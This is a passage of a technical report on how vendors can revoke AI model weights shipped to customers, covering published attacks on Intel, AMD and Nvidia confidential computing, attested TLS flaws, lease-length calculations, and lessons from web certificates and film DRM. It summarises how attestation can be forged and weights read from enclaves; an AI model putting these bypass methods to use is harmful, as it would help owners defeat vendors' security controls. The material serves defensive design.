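On Intel TDX, they used this to take control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach. They then started their own virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement (the fingerprint of the software it started with) with that of a trusted virtual machine. The hardware signed a valid attestation report containing the false measurement. This is the most worrying result for a model vendor, because a customer could use the same attack to pass off a runtime altered to ignore withdrawals as a trusted one.

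The researchers also switched another user's virtual machine into debug mode, which let them copy its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation showed nothing unusual. The debug-mode attack worked only in TDX's default mode, whereas the forged measurement also worked in its stronger one. The effect on AMD's system was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

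De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked virtual machines, not software licences, so nobody has shown DDRop restoring permission to run a withdrawn model. It would probably work if the enclave kept the permission in ordinary server memory, because the device replays old memory values. A hardware counter like those that stop update rollback would help only if the enclave checked it each time it used the permission and the attacker could not also replay the result of the check.

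Intel's version of SGX for PCs could detect replayed memory, and its encryption changed with every write, which also defeats TEE.fail's method. But it could protect only 512 megabytes, too little for a 4-gigabyte model such as Gemini Nano. The server version raised the limit to 1 terabyte by giving up both protections. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly because of its performance (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

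### Why the chip makers exclude physical attacks

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). Intel and AMD gave the same answer to DDRop.

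This position is defensible for a large data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that an attacker there would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks, install the equipment on a live server and leave no trace. The cloud company would also lose a lot of business if anyone found out.

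The argument doesn't help a vendor whose model runs in the customer's building, because the person with the most reason to attack the server also has physical access to it. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain projects, which used the chips so they wouldn't have to trust each computer's operator, even though the chip makers assume that the operator provides the physical security.

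Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors with a firmware update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

### Fabricked, a flaw that firmware could fix

Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich forged attestation on AMD servers without touching the hardware. Their attack, Fabricked, requires control of the software that runs the virtual machines and of the motherboard firmware that starts the server. AMD's design treats both as untrusted, so AMD accepted responsibility for fixing the flaw.

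When the server starts, a security processor on the chip sets up a table that records who may use each part of memory. The altered firmware sent the table's entries to the wrong place, leaving the table incomplete. The chip still reported that setup had succeeded, and the server's operator could then change the table at will.

The researchers recorded the measurement of an approved virtual machine, started an altered one, and gave it the approved measurement. The forgery worked every time. They also switched on debug mode in a running virtual machine, which took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials. The virtual machine could not detect the change. Because an operator could switch on debug mode after attestation, a vendor could check an accurate report and send the weights, and the operator could then read them from memory.

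Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD released fixes for its server chips between 26 November and 15 December, and published its notice, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the following April.

### Refusing old firmware

An update from AMD doesn't protect a vendor if the attacker owns the server, because the owner can decline to install it. But the vendor can refuse to send anything to a server that hasn't been updated. Each attestation report includes security version numbers for the chip's firmware, and AMD's notice gives the lowest number for firmware with the Fabricked fix. The vendor should reject any report with a number below 5 for the EPYC 9005 series or below 28 for the 9004 series.

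An attacker can't easily use Fabricked to bypass this check. It lets them replace a virtual machine's measurement but doesn't reveal the chip's signing key, so the chip should still report its firmware version correctly. According to Sakurai, the attestation keys also change with every security update, which makes it harder to pass off an old version as a new one.

The check also locks honest customers out of the model until they update, and some of them have to wait for a fix. AMD released the fix for its embedded EPYC 9005 chips, which are meant for industrial and other specialised equipment, on 13 April 2026, 138 days after the fix for the server version. A vendor that required the new firmware from the day the server fix came out would have locked out every customer with the embedded chip for those 138 days.

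Vendors could not have demanded it so early, because they didn't know about the flaw until AMD's notice on 14 April. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of disclosure is awkward. Cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do because they install the fixes, but the hardware is also supposed to keep those providers out.

A minimum version excludes only flaws that somebody has found and fixed. In XCA's *Mior* (2026), researchers from ETH Zurich again forged attestation reports on an AMD server by interfering with how it started. Mior uses a different flaw, which the Fabricked fix doesn't close, so a vendor that required that fix would still have accepted the forgeries. The attack needs a device such as a graphics card in the server, which an owner can easily add. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*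 (2026), the debug-mode version worked in all 1,000 attempts, and AMD planned to send server makers the firmware fix for it in December 2026.

Version checks don't stop TEE.fail or DDRop. The Intel server whose key was stolen was already running the newest firmware, so the vendor cannot require a newer version. Someone with the stolen key can also put anything they like in the attestation report. With DDRop, the hardware signs the false measurement. The only similar rule that would exclude these attacks is to refuse every processor with the weakness. For TEE.fail, that would mean refusing at least Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and its Xeon 6, including those owned by honest customers.

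A vendor may fix a flaw even if it considers the attack outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces a firmware update for one such attack, and the attestation report includes a marker that shows whether a server has the fix. AMD could do this because the weakness was in firmware.

### Attested connections that reach the wrong machine

A vendor that receives a genuine report from an updated chip may still be wrong about which machine it is connected to. Web connections normally use TLS, a protocol in which the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds evidence about the server's hardware and software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard, in which this evidence replaces the certificate. The client then learns that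 it has reached a genuine chip running the right software, but not whose chip it is.

In a diversion attack, an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world redirects the connection to that machine. Needing a key used to offer some protection, but TEE.fail made one available for less than $1,000. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, distinguishes diversion from a relay attack, in which a machine passes off another machine's genuine evidence as its own. A relay attack requires other secrets from the connection but no attestation key. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented relays. The affected products include the system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp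 messages with AI.

A vendor could lose its weights this way even if its customer was honest. The vendor would see a valid report, send the decryption key, and never learn that the key had gone to a machine in somebody else's laboratory. A dishonest customer could also use a relay to get around a revocation. If the vendor had barred server A, the customer could answer the vendor's check with evidence from server B and run the model on A.

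In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the fault is in how these protocols tie attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, but the distinction is correct, so better protocols can fix the problem. Sardar recommends setting up the secure connection first, then asking for fresh evidence tied to it. Sardar knows of no attack on this approach, but a formal proof is still in progress.

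The vendor should also check which machine it is dealing with. In Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it owns, and the verifier compares this with the identifier in the attestation evidence. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds. The chip maker's own certificate ties each attestation key to one chip, so an attacker can't use a key stolen from one server to impersonate another. The organisation can also revoke a single server's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

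A vendor could use certificates like these to give keys only to servers it has registered. A list of accepted machines would be better than a list of barred ones, because a factory reset can give an Intel server a new identifier, as the Ritual engineer's essay explains. But TEE Anchor assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines. When the customer is the attacker, the certificate correctly identifies the server requesting the weights but doesn't show whether the customer has tampered with it.

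### AI chips, laptops and servers on the customer's premises

Graphics chips with their own protection still depend on the main processor for security. Chuang and colleagues used forged Intel reports to pass off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model interface that passed Nvidia's attestation check even though its computation was unprotected. They did not have to extract a key from the Nvidia chip. A vendor that checked both reports would still have sent its weights to a machine whose owner could copy them.

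De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop is no cause for concern for laptops and phones. It targets servers, and the device fits between a memory module and its slot, which phones don't have. A vendor can't infer from this how well a phone's enclave would resist an attack designed for phones, or estimate what such an attack would cost from the prices of $159 and $1,000. A vendor that wants to rely on a phone's enclave for revocation should ask its maker whether the enclave can detect replayed memory, and whether the maker's security promises cover attacks by an owner who opens the phone.

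A server on a customer's premises is much more exposed. If it has one of the affected Intel or AMD chips, the published attacks apply directly, and the customer has as much time as it likes to carry them out. The vendor can make Fabricked and similar attacks harder by supplying a server whose motherboard accepts only firmware signed by its maker. However, AMD's attestation works independently of this protection, so the vendor can't use attestation to confirm that the customer hasn't replaced the board.

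The price of the attack alone is unlikely to deter such a customer. The offline licences that researchers found in 2020 cost at least $50,000 a year, more than 300 times the price of DDRop's parts, and the DDRop team has published its designs and code. The attack still takes skill, and a large company would risk a lawsuit to save on a licence. Those deterrents may be enough to protect an ordinary commercial model. If losing the weights would be unacceptable, the vendor should keep them in a guarded data centre and let the customer use the model remotely.

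## Revocation lists, online checks and expiring leases: how long the horizon should be

A vendor that ships model weights to customers must decide in advance how to stop the official runtime from using them. It can send devices a list of withdrawn versions, require the runtime to get permission from a server, or issue leases that expire unless it renews them. This choice determines the revocation horizon for customers who don't modify the runtime.

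### Three ways to withdraw a model

With a revocation list, the vendor signs a file naming the withdrawn versions, and the runtime refuses to load any model on it. The list can be very small, since the fingerprint of a weights file takes 32 bytes and 1,000 of them would take 32 kilobytes. But an offline device keeps its old list and continues to run the withdrawn model, so a list alone sets no finite horizon for when the model stops running.

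In an online check, the runtime contacts the vendor's server to confirm that it may still use the model, either when loading the model or before every request. The vendor can cut off connected devices within minutes, but the runtime also needs a rule for when the server doesn't respond. Browsers have the same problem with website certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* distinguishes "hard fail" (also called fail-closed), which treats a certificate of unknown status as invalid, from "soft fail" (fail-open), which treats it as valid. A model that fails closed can't be used offline, while one that fails open keeps running for anybody who blocks the vendor's server with a firewall.

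A lease is a signed permission with an end date, held on the device. The device works offline until that date and then stops without needing a message from the vendor. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) uses similar permissions between organisations that share data. The receiving computer can reject an expired permission without contacting anyone. The issuer must either distribute a notice when it revokes a permission early or keep permissions so short that it can wait for them to expire.

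Revocation lists and online checks can both work like expiring leases. If the runtime may reuse the server's answer for a week, the online check is in effect a seven-day lease. The same is true of a revocation list if the runtime stops working when its copy is more than a week old. In each case, the main choice is how long a device may run the model without hearing from the vendor.

It also matters who enforces the rule.

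| Enforced by | What an owner must do to get round it |
|---|---|
| The app | Alter the app, or run the weights in another program |
| The operating system | Take control of the system, for example by jailbreaking a phone |
| A secure enclave | Break the enclave, replay its old memory or control its clock |
| The vendor's server | Obtain the part of the model that only the server has, or train a surrogate |

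A server is the strongest enforcer only if it supplies something the model needs, as in the cloud version of SLIP. If it only answers yes or no, the software on the device that acts on the answer does the enforcing.

Enclaves may become a practical place to check the lease, even on phones. Huang and colleagues describe TZ-LLM, which runs a language model inside the protected area of an Arm processor and enlarges that area's memory as needed. An enclave that decrypts the weights each time it loads them could stop doing so once the lease expires.

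### The precedent of web certificates

The web has tried all three methods on a large scale. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the issuer revokes the certificate, and browsers should reject it.

Browsers used to rely heavily on online checks with the certificate issuer. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, explains why this worked badly. The volume of requests can overwhelm the issuers' servers. A page that loads content from many domains may need dozens of checks, any of which can time out. The checks also raise privacy concerns.

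The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made online checks optional and revocation lists compulsory. Issuers voted 28 to 1 in favor, and all three browser makers that took part supported it. Ristić reported in *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* (2025) that Let's Encrypt, the issuer with the most certificates, planned to drop online checks in May 2025.

Lists have improved since then. *SC-63* requires issuers to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation, and otherwise every four or seven days. Most browsers store only a small fraction of all revocations. Firefox now stores all of them, using the system described in Mozilla's *CRLite*, and Mozilla says this takes about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. Issuers produce tens of millions of certificates daily. A model vendor has far fewer versions to track, so the size of its list should never be a problem.

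Even a complete list depends on the issuer acting in time. DigiCert, a large issuer, says the rules allow 24 hours for some revocations and up to five days for others. The forum acknowledges that revocation doesn't consistently happen on schedule, but calls expiry "incredibly reliable" because browsers reject expired certificates automatically.

The forum has therefore shortened the life of certificates. Its first rules allowed 60 months. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the current schedule:

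| Date of issue | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Nobody voted against it. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported it.

McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced that any Let's Encrypt customer could choose a certificate lasting 160 hours. A thief who steals its key can misuse it for less than a week, instead of up to 90 days. Ristić, in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates*, notes that certificates of up to seven days carry no revocation information, which makes them pure leases.

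The vast majority of the certificates that Let's Encrypt issues still last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days to encourage automatic renewal while leaving site owners enough time to renew by hand. It is now comfortable with shorter periods because automation has become common. Model vendors should expect the same constraint and shorten their leases only as fast as their customers' renewals become reliable.

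The comparison with web certificates has two limits. First, a website is online whenever a visitor needs its certificate, so it can easily renew every week, but a ship's maintenance assistant may not be able to. Second, browsers check certificates to protect their users, who have no reason to interfere, whereas a model lease restricts the person whose device enforces it. The web's experience is therefore good evidence that leases work on devices whose owners cooperate, but not that they work against hostile owners.

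### A bound on the horizon

The horizon for a lease is easy to calculate. Suppose the vendor decides to withdraw a model at time t₀ and needs at most d to stop renewing leases. The last lease then starts no later than t₀ + d. It lasts for a period L, after which the runtime may allow a grace period G. If the device's clock can be slow by up to ε, the device may stop that much later. The horizon H therefore satisfies

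H ≤ d + L + G + ε

If the vendor needs 4 hours to stop renewals, the lease lasts 14 days, the grace period is 2 days and the clock error is 1 hour, the total is 16 days and 5 hours. If the vendor needed 24 hours to stop renewals, the total would rise only to 17 days and 1 hour, so the length of the lease matters far more than how fast the vendor reacts.

Each new lease has to run from the moment of renewal. If the vendor added 14 days to the end of the existing lease every time, a phone that renewed daily for a month would build up more than a year of permission.

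The runtime also has to check the lease during use, because a program that checks only at startup could run for weeks after the lease ends. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) tested a design for a similar problem, in which leases let AI agents use remote tools. The full design blocked all 190 attacks it was meant to stop. Without its freshness checks, attackers could again use out-of-date approvals.

### When the owner controls the clock

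The bound fails if the owner can set back the clock. Someone with a lease that expires on 30 June can reset the date to 17 June every evening, and the lease will never expire. Resetting the date doesn't modify the runtime, so the device still falls within the definition of the horizon, but ε and therefore H no longer have an upper limit.

The runtime can make this harder by recording the latest time it has seen and refusing to run if the clock shows an earlier time. But the owner can restore an old backup of that record, just as with a stored version number. A device that can't reach a trusted time server therefore needs a protected clock that keeps running when the power is off, and storage the owner can't roll back.

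A lease can also limit use instead of days. A lease for 1,000 answers would last 20 days on a device that gives 50 answers a day, whatever its clock shows, and 19 years on a device that gives one answer a week. The vendor then has no useful bound in days, but it knows how many more answers each device can get from the withdrawn model. If the harm comes from the answers, that may be the more important number. The vendor can also apply both limits and end the lease when the first is reached, if the owner can't reset the count.

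### What a short lease costs honest users

A shorter lease stops a withdrawn model sooner, but it also stops a good model more often on devices that have merely been offline. Suppose that devices check in at random, once every three days on average, and that each check-in starts a new lease of L days with no grace period. A device has no valid lease if it hasn't checked in for more than L days. The share of the time that this happens is

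e^(−L/3)

The table gives the results for this illustrative fleet. The last column is the same probability multiplied by about 122, the number of check-ins in a year.

| Lease | Share of time without permission | Interruptions per device per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 37% | 45 |
| 7 days | 9.7% | 12 |
| 14 days | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| 30 days | Under 0.01% | 0.006 |

Because check-ins are random, each interruption lasts three days on average. A device with a 14-day lease is without its model 0.9% of the time, so it typically has about one interruption a year. In a fleet of 10 million, about 94,000 devices would be without their model at any moment.

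These figures are probably too pessimistic for phones, since an owner who sees a warning can often connect at once. Devices that connect less often would be without permission more of the time. If they connected every 30 days on average, a 14-day lease would leave them without permission 63% of the time.

The formula also gives a rule for choosing the lease. If devices connect every m days on average and the vendor accepts a share p of time without permission, it needs

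L = m ln(1/p)

For a share of 1%, the lease should be 4.6 times the average interval between connections.

A grace period has the same effect as a longer lease, because both formulas depend only on the sum of L and G. Adding two days to a 14-day lease, as either lease or grace, reduces the time without permission to 0.5%. A separate grace period is worthwhile only if the runtime does something different during it, such as warning the user or turning off the riskiest features.

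Short leases also make the vendor's own failures more serious. If the renewal server were down for two days, the share of devices without permission would reach e^(−(L−2)/3) by the end of the outage. That share would rise from 0.9% to 1.8% with 14-day leases, and from 37% to 72% with three-day leases.

### Why a short horizon does little against extraction

These drawbacks are not worth accepting in the hope of preventing extraction, because one extracted copy of the weights is enough to supply everyone else. In an illustrative fleet of 10 million devices, if one owner per million devices extracted the weights each year, there would be ten extractions a year, with the first expected after about 36 days.

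Vendors usually withdraw a model after it has been in use for a while. If this one had been out for 100 days, the chance that somebody had already extracted it would be 93.5%. With a 30-day horizon, that chance would rise to 97.2% by the time the last official copy stopped, compared with 94.1% for a three-day horizon. Shortening the horizon from 30 days to three would therefore reduce the chance of extraction by about three percentage points.

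The assumed extraction rate is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If extraction is common, it has probably happened before the withdrawal, and if it is rare, it is unlikely to happen in the 27 days the vendor saves. For a model that has been out for 100 days, no constant rate makes the difference larger than 8.5 percentage points.

Vendors should therefore choose the horizon that best serves honest users and the people their devices affect. To reduce extraction, they have to make it harder from the day of release.

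### Leases and attested deletion in enclaves

An enclave can enforce a lease and confirm that it has deleted its copy of the weights. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* describes a system of this kind, PKUS, built by Cai, An and colleagues (2025). It lets companies offer specialist knowledge, such as legal procedures, as adapters on someone else's server. The adapters run in enclaves, while the base model runs on ordinary graphics processors.

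Each enclave has a table of clients who may use the adapter, and can set an expiry time or a maximum number of requests for each client. The enclave's attestation includes a hash of these rules, so the adapter's owner can check that the enclave is applying the agreed version.

The adapter's owner withdraws it by sending the enclave a signed request. The enclave checks the signature and overwrites the relevant memory with zeros. It then produces a final attestation with a marker that confirms the revocation. Without a valid marker, the owner has no confirmation that the enclave deleted anything.

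In tests on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, requests to the system took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long as on graphics processors alone. Running the whole model in an enclave took roughly 10 to 17 times as long. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the better of two standard fine-tuning methods.

Attested deletion is useful evidence, but only about one enclave. It doesn't show that no other copy exists, and someone with a stolen attestation key could sign the deletion marker without deleting anything. The server's operator also carries the messages, so it could fail to deliver the revocation request. The adapter's owner would notice that no marker had arrived, but the adapter would keep working until the lease ended. A vendor therefore needs an expiry date even if it can order deletion.

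PKUS also appears to have a more basic weakness against a hostile operator. At each adapted layer, the graphics processor sends the enclave a list of numbers x and receives ΔWx, where ΔW is the adapter's secret change to the weights. If x has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, the result is one column of ΔW. For a layer with 1,280 inputs, 1,280 such requests would reveal the whole matrix. SLIP adds noise to prevent this, but Cai and colleagues describe no similar protection. A limit on requests would have to be very strict, because generating one long answer already takes hundreds of calls to each layer.

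### Repeated checks with AttestLLM

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the whole model outside the enclave and uses the enclave to check that the model is the authorised one. Before shipping the model, the device maker slightly changes its weights so that each layer's outputs contain a hidden signature, or watermark. A timer inside the enclave triggers regular checks. Each time, the enclave chooses a few layers at random, copies them in and looks for the watermark. If a check fails, the enclave blocks the model and resets the device. It also stops the model if it gets no response in time.

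Suppose that an attacker has replaced t of a model's M layers and the enclave checks k layers in each round. The chance that r rounds miss every replaced layer is

[C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the attacker has replaced 4 of 32 layers and the enclave checks 4 at a time, one round misses them 57% of the time, but ten rounds miss them only 0.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest a check every 50 tokens (word fragments) for sensitive uses, so ten rounds would take 500 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

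Vendors could adapt this method to revocation by having the enclave reject the watermark of a withdrawn version. However, Zhang and colleagues designed it for cases where a reseller installs an unauthorised model on a device. They assume that the operating system is trustworthy, which it isn't if the device's owner is the attacker. The method also wouldn't check a copy on another computer.

### Offline licences for chips

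*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes leases for AI chips, in which a signed licence allows a chip to do a fixed amount of work. The chip counts its work and halts at the limit unless its memory holds another unused licence. Storing several licences prevents needless interruptions. The chip could also compare its hardware clocks with one another to detect tampering.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that such licences work even at air-gapped sites, because someone can carry them in on physical media. As a precedent, they cite Intel On Demand, which activates features on server processors after the sale. They expect a firmware version to be easy to introduce but not very resistant to tampering. They also warn that attackers might forge licences.

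A model vendor could copy two features of chip licensing, the counting of work and delivery by hand. But a chip licence is unsuitable for withdrawing a single model, because refusing to renew it would also stop everything else the customer runs on the chip.

### How long the horizon should be

Most vendors do best with a revocation list combined with a lease. The list stops the model on connected devices within about a day, and the lease limits how long it can run on the rest. The vendor has to choose the lease length before it knows what will go wrong, so it should consider the worst harm the model could plausibly do.

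The horizons below are suggestions based on the calculations above, not an industry standard. They use the connectivity levels that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose.

| Level | Ordinary model, such as a text summariser | Model that could do serious harm, such as a medical adviser |
|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | 7 days | Minutes to hours, with a server check that fails closed |
| C1, edge-assisted | 30 days | 3 to 7 days |
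| C2, offline-capable | Longest planned time offline plus 30 days | Longest planned time offline plus 7 days |
| C3, controlled updates | 1 year | Twice the usual interval between deliveries |
| C4, air-gapped | No expiry, or 1 year if staff already bring in updates | 90 days, with new leases on removable media |

A phone that connects once a day on average would be without a valid lease 0.7% of the time if leases lasted five days. A five-day lease fits within a seven-day horizon and leaves almost two days for stopping renewals, the grace period and clock error. A medical adviser on a ship whose longest voyage is 45 days would have a horizon of 52 days. The vendor shouldn't put the adviser on the ship if it would be unacceptable for a faulty one to keep running that long.

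Renewing a lease takes far less data than updating a model. A signed lease can be a few hundred bytes, so a ship could receive one over a satellite link that is too slow for a 4-gigabyte file. A factory behind a one-way gateway could also receive leases, since the device doesn't have to send anything back. If customers set up such a channel, the vendor can use much shorter horizons than those suggested in the table for C2 and C3.

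A protective model, by contrast, should normally fail open and keep running until its replacement arrives. A phishing filter that misses many messages, for example, may still be better than no filter. A vendor should let such a model expire only if running it is worse than having no model.

### Ownership, deletion and equipment that must not stop

Many customers will object that a lease lets the vendor disable a model they have bought. The vendor could use this power to force them to pay for a newer version, or could go out of business and stop renewing leases. These risks are a good reason not to use leases for harmless models. Where a lease is justified, the vendor should disclose it before the sale and commit to a short list of reasons for refusing renewal. It could also give a third party a final lease with no expiry date, to be released if the vendor closes.

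Remote deletion is harder to justify than disabling a model. To meet the horizon, the runtime only has to stop using the weights, and the vendor can reverse that if it has made a mistake or if a thief steals the revocation key and orders every device to stop. Requiring several signatures on a revocation order would reduce the risk of such a theft disabling every device. Deletion also removes the old model that Heirloom needs to preserve a user's personalisation. In most cases, the vendor should disable the model at once and delete it some weeks later. Private data in the weights is a reason to delete the model immediately.

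Some equipment can't safely stop on a fixed date. If a model helps control a machine, losing the model mid-job could be more dangerous than letting the job finish. The runtime should warn the operator well before the lease ends and never cut off a job in progress. Once the lease has ended and the job is done, the equipment should switch to a simpler mode that its makers have tested without the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar compromise for chips, which could run at reduced capacity when their licence expires.

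If the equipment has no safe mode without the model, the vendor should not use a lease. Instead, it should send the operator a signed notice that explains the fault, and the operator should decide when to stop. The vendor then has no guaranteed horizon, which it should consider before supplying the model.

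## What copy protection for films shows about revoking keys

Film companies have been trying to shut out hostile device owners for about twenty years, far longer than AI vendors have. They supply encrypted films to players, phones and televisions whose owners may want to copy the films. Each device has a secret key, sometimes shared across its product line, that it needs to get the key that decrypts a film. If an attacker extracts the secret key, the companies can stop that key from unlocking new films, but they can't do anything about films people have already copied.

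### Blacklisting on Blu-ray

AACS is the encryption system for Blu-ray discs and HD-DVD, a rival format that failed. The computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman analysed it in 2007 on Freedom to Tinker, the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

An authorised player uses its device keys and a header on each disc to work out the key that decrypts the film. Princeton CITP's *AACS: Blacklisting, Oracles, and Traitor Tracing* explains that disc makers blacklist a player by changing the header on new discs so that the player's keys no longer work on them. Anyone with the extracted keys can still decrypt discs already sold, because the headers on those discs don't change.

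The first leaked player key appeared online in February 2007, and the first discs to blacklist it were due in shops on 22 May. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes part of the delay to a contract that entitled player makers to 90 days' notice, so that they could update their products first.

Buyers who got the new discs early confirmed that the leaked keys had stopped working. But on 17 May, five days before the release date, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program to handle the new discs. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the blacklist took effect. The AACS authority could identify and blacklist that key too, but only after another 90 days' notice. Even if the contracts had required less notice, pressing and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks.

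### Felten and Halderman's model

Princeton CITP's *AACS: Modeling the Battle* treats this contest as a game between the AACS authority and a single attacker. It uses four quantities:

- MVP, the marginal value of protection, is the revenue the studios would earn if AACS were unbreakable, minus what they would earn if it had no effect.
- L is the commercial life of a disc. The value of protecting a disc falls in proportion to e^(−t/L), where t is the number of days since its release.
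- C is the average number of days the attacker takes to extract the keys of another player.
- R is the time the attacker waits after each blacklisting before using a new key.

An attacker with a working key can wipe out the remaining value of every disc released so far. Using the key exposes it, so the authority can then blacklist it and protect future discs. The attacker does best by holding back each new key until R days have passed, so that more discs are on sale when the attack comes. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep a share of the MVP of roughly

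C / (C + L)

The formula is easiest to derive for an attacker who uses every key at once. The chance that a disc is still safe after t days is then e^(−t/C). Multiplying this by the value that the disc earns at that time, and adding up over all times, gives

∫ (1/L) e^(−t/L) e^(−t/C) dt = C / (C + L)

If the attacker needs three weeks per player (C) and a disc sells for about 12 weeks (L), the studios keep 3/15, or 20%, of what perfect protection would have earned them. Felten and Halderman had no good data for either number. They guessed that C would be weeks and L months, in which case AACS would protect only a small share of those earnings.

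In the model, the authority can blacklist a key as soon as the attacker uses it. If blacklisting instead takes D days, and extractions happen at random, the chance that the attacker finds no new key in that time is e^(−D/C). With C at 21 days and a 90-day delay, that chance is 1.4%, so the attacker will almost certainly have a replacement ready when the blacklist takes effect. A 21-day delay raises the chance to 37%, and a one-day delay to 95%. SlySoft's spare key is consistent with the model, but one case isn't enough to confirm it.

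The authority may do better by leaving a compromised key alone. Princeton CITP's *AACS: Game Theory of Blacklisting* (2007) considers an attacker who has a player's keys and keeps them secret to avoid blacklisting, but publishes the keys to a few films each week. If the authority blacklists the player anyway, the attacker no longer has a reason to hide the player's keys and can publish them, which lets anyone decrypt every older disc. Once attackers understand this, they can publish film keys just slowly enough that blacklisting isn't worthwhile.

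### PlayReady and the spare certificate

A streaming service can revoke a device without pressing new discs, because the app asks a licence server for the key to a film and the server can refuse. It can refuse keys for old films as well as new ones, which a disc maker can't do. The exception is licences already stored on the device, which work much like leases. *Your DRM Can Watch You Too* (2023) lists duration, renewal and offline storage settings in licences for Widevine, Google's protection system.

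Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation* describes how PlayReady, its copy protection system, revokes clients. Microsoft maintains a list of revoked clients, which licence servers download. The companies that run the servers must update their copy every week. Devices receive a newer list when theirs is out of date, sometimes with a licence, and check it before passing a film to another device. A guide by the software company Fora Soft says PlayReady 4.8 has a stricter rule that requires a server to fetch the new list before it issues a key.

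A weekly update is fast, but it can revoke a certificate only after Microsoft adds it to the list. In July 2022, the research lab Security Explorations told Microsoft that it had broken PlayReady on set-top boxes belonging to the pay-TV company Canal+. Microsoft agreed that the certificate these boxes shared was compromised, but decided not to revoke it immediately. It saw no sign of large-scale piracy or strong pressure from content owners, and it expected to act once the manufacturer had fixed the boxes.

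Waiting for a fix makes some sense, since a new certificate on the same boxes could leak in the same way. The argument about piracy is weaker. Security Explorations points out that the hole had been open for more than four years and that nobody had marked the films to identify copies from Canal+. The lab's 2022 attack still worked in late March 2024, according to Bournemouth University CERT's *Microsoft PlayReady deficiencies / content key sniffing on Windows*.

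Microsoft revoked the certificate on 12 August 2024, 22 months after its PlayReady team first contacted the lab. In Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady WMRMECC256 Key / root key issue (attack #5)* (2024), published the next day, the researcher Adam Gowdiak said that the lab had its attack working again in less than an hour. It had replaced the revoked certificate with one for a Windows PC. Canal+'s server accepted this because both kinds of certificate led back to a root key it trusted, and it did not check whether the request came from a subscriber's box. (Gowdiak first described a single root key for the whole system, then corrected the number to two.)

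The lab already had the Windows certificate and its private keys from earlier attacks, so the hour is how long it took to swap in a spare, as SlySoft had done, not how long it takes to extract a new key. Microsoft doesn't consider the server's behaviour a bug, because it leaves each streaming service to check subscribers. It told the lab that "a client-side secret theft is game over" if a service gets this wrong.

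Attackers may also be able to get spare certificates easily. Security Explorations' *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)* (2025) reports that Microsoft's activation service issued certificates for made-up Windows hardware, with no apparent limit on their number. Revoking these certificates one at a time would not work, because an attacker could keep getting new ones.

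In summer 2025, somebody published PlayReady certificates on the code-sharing site GitHub, for both software protection and the stronger hardware-based level. The hardware level is meant for the highest-quality films, including those in 4K (Red Hot Cyber, 2025). Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had the hardware-level certificates taken down, along with two copies of the collection. The software-level certificates were still online at the end of July, according to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*.

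Amazon suspended the Prime Video accounts of people who had used leaked certificates and already had the files. An AI vendor can do the same only if using its model requires an account.

### Widevine's timetable

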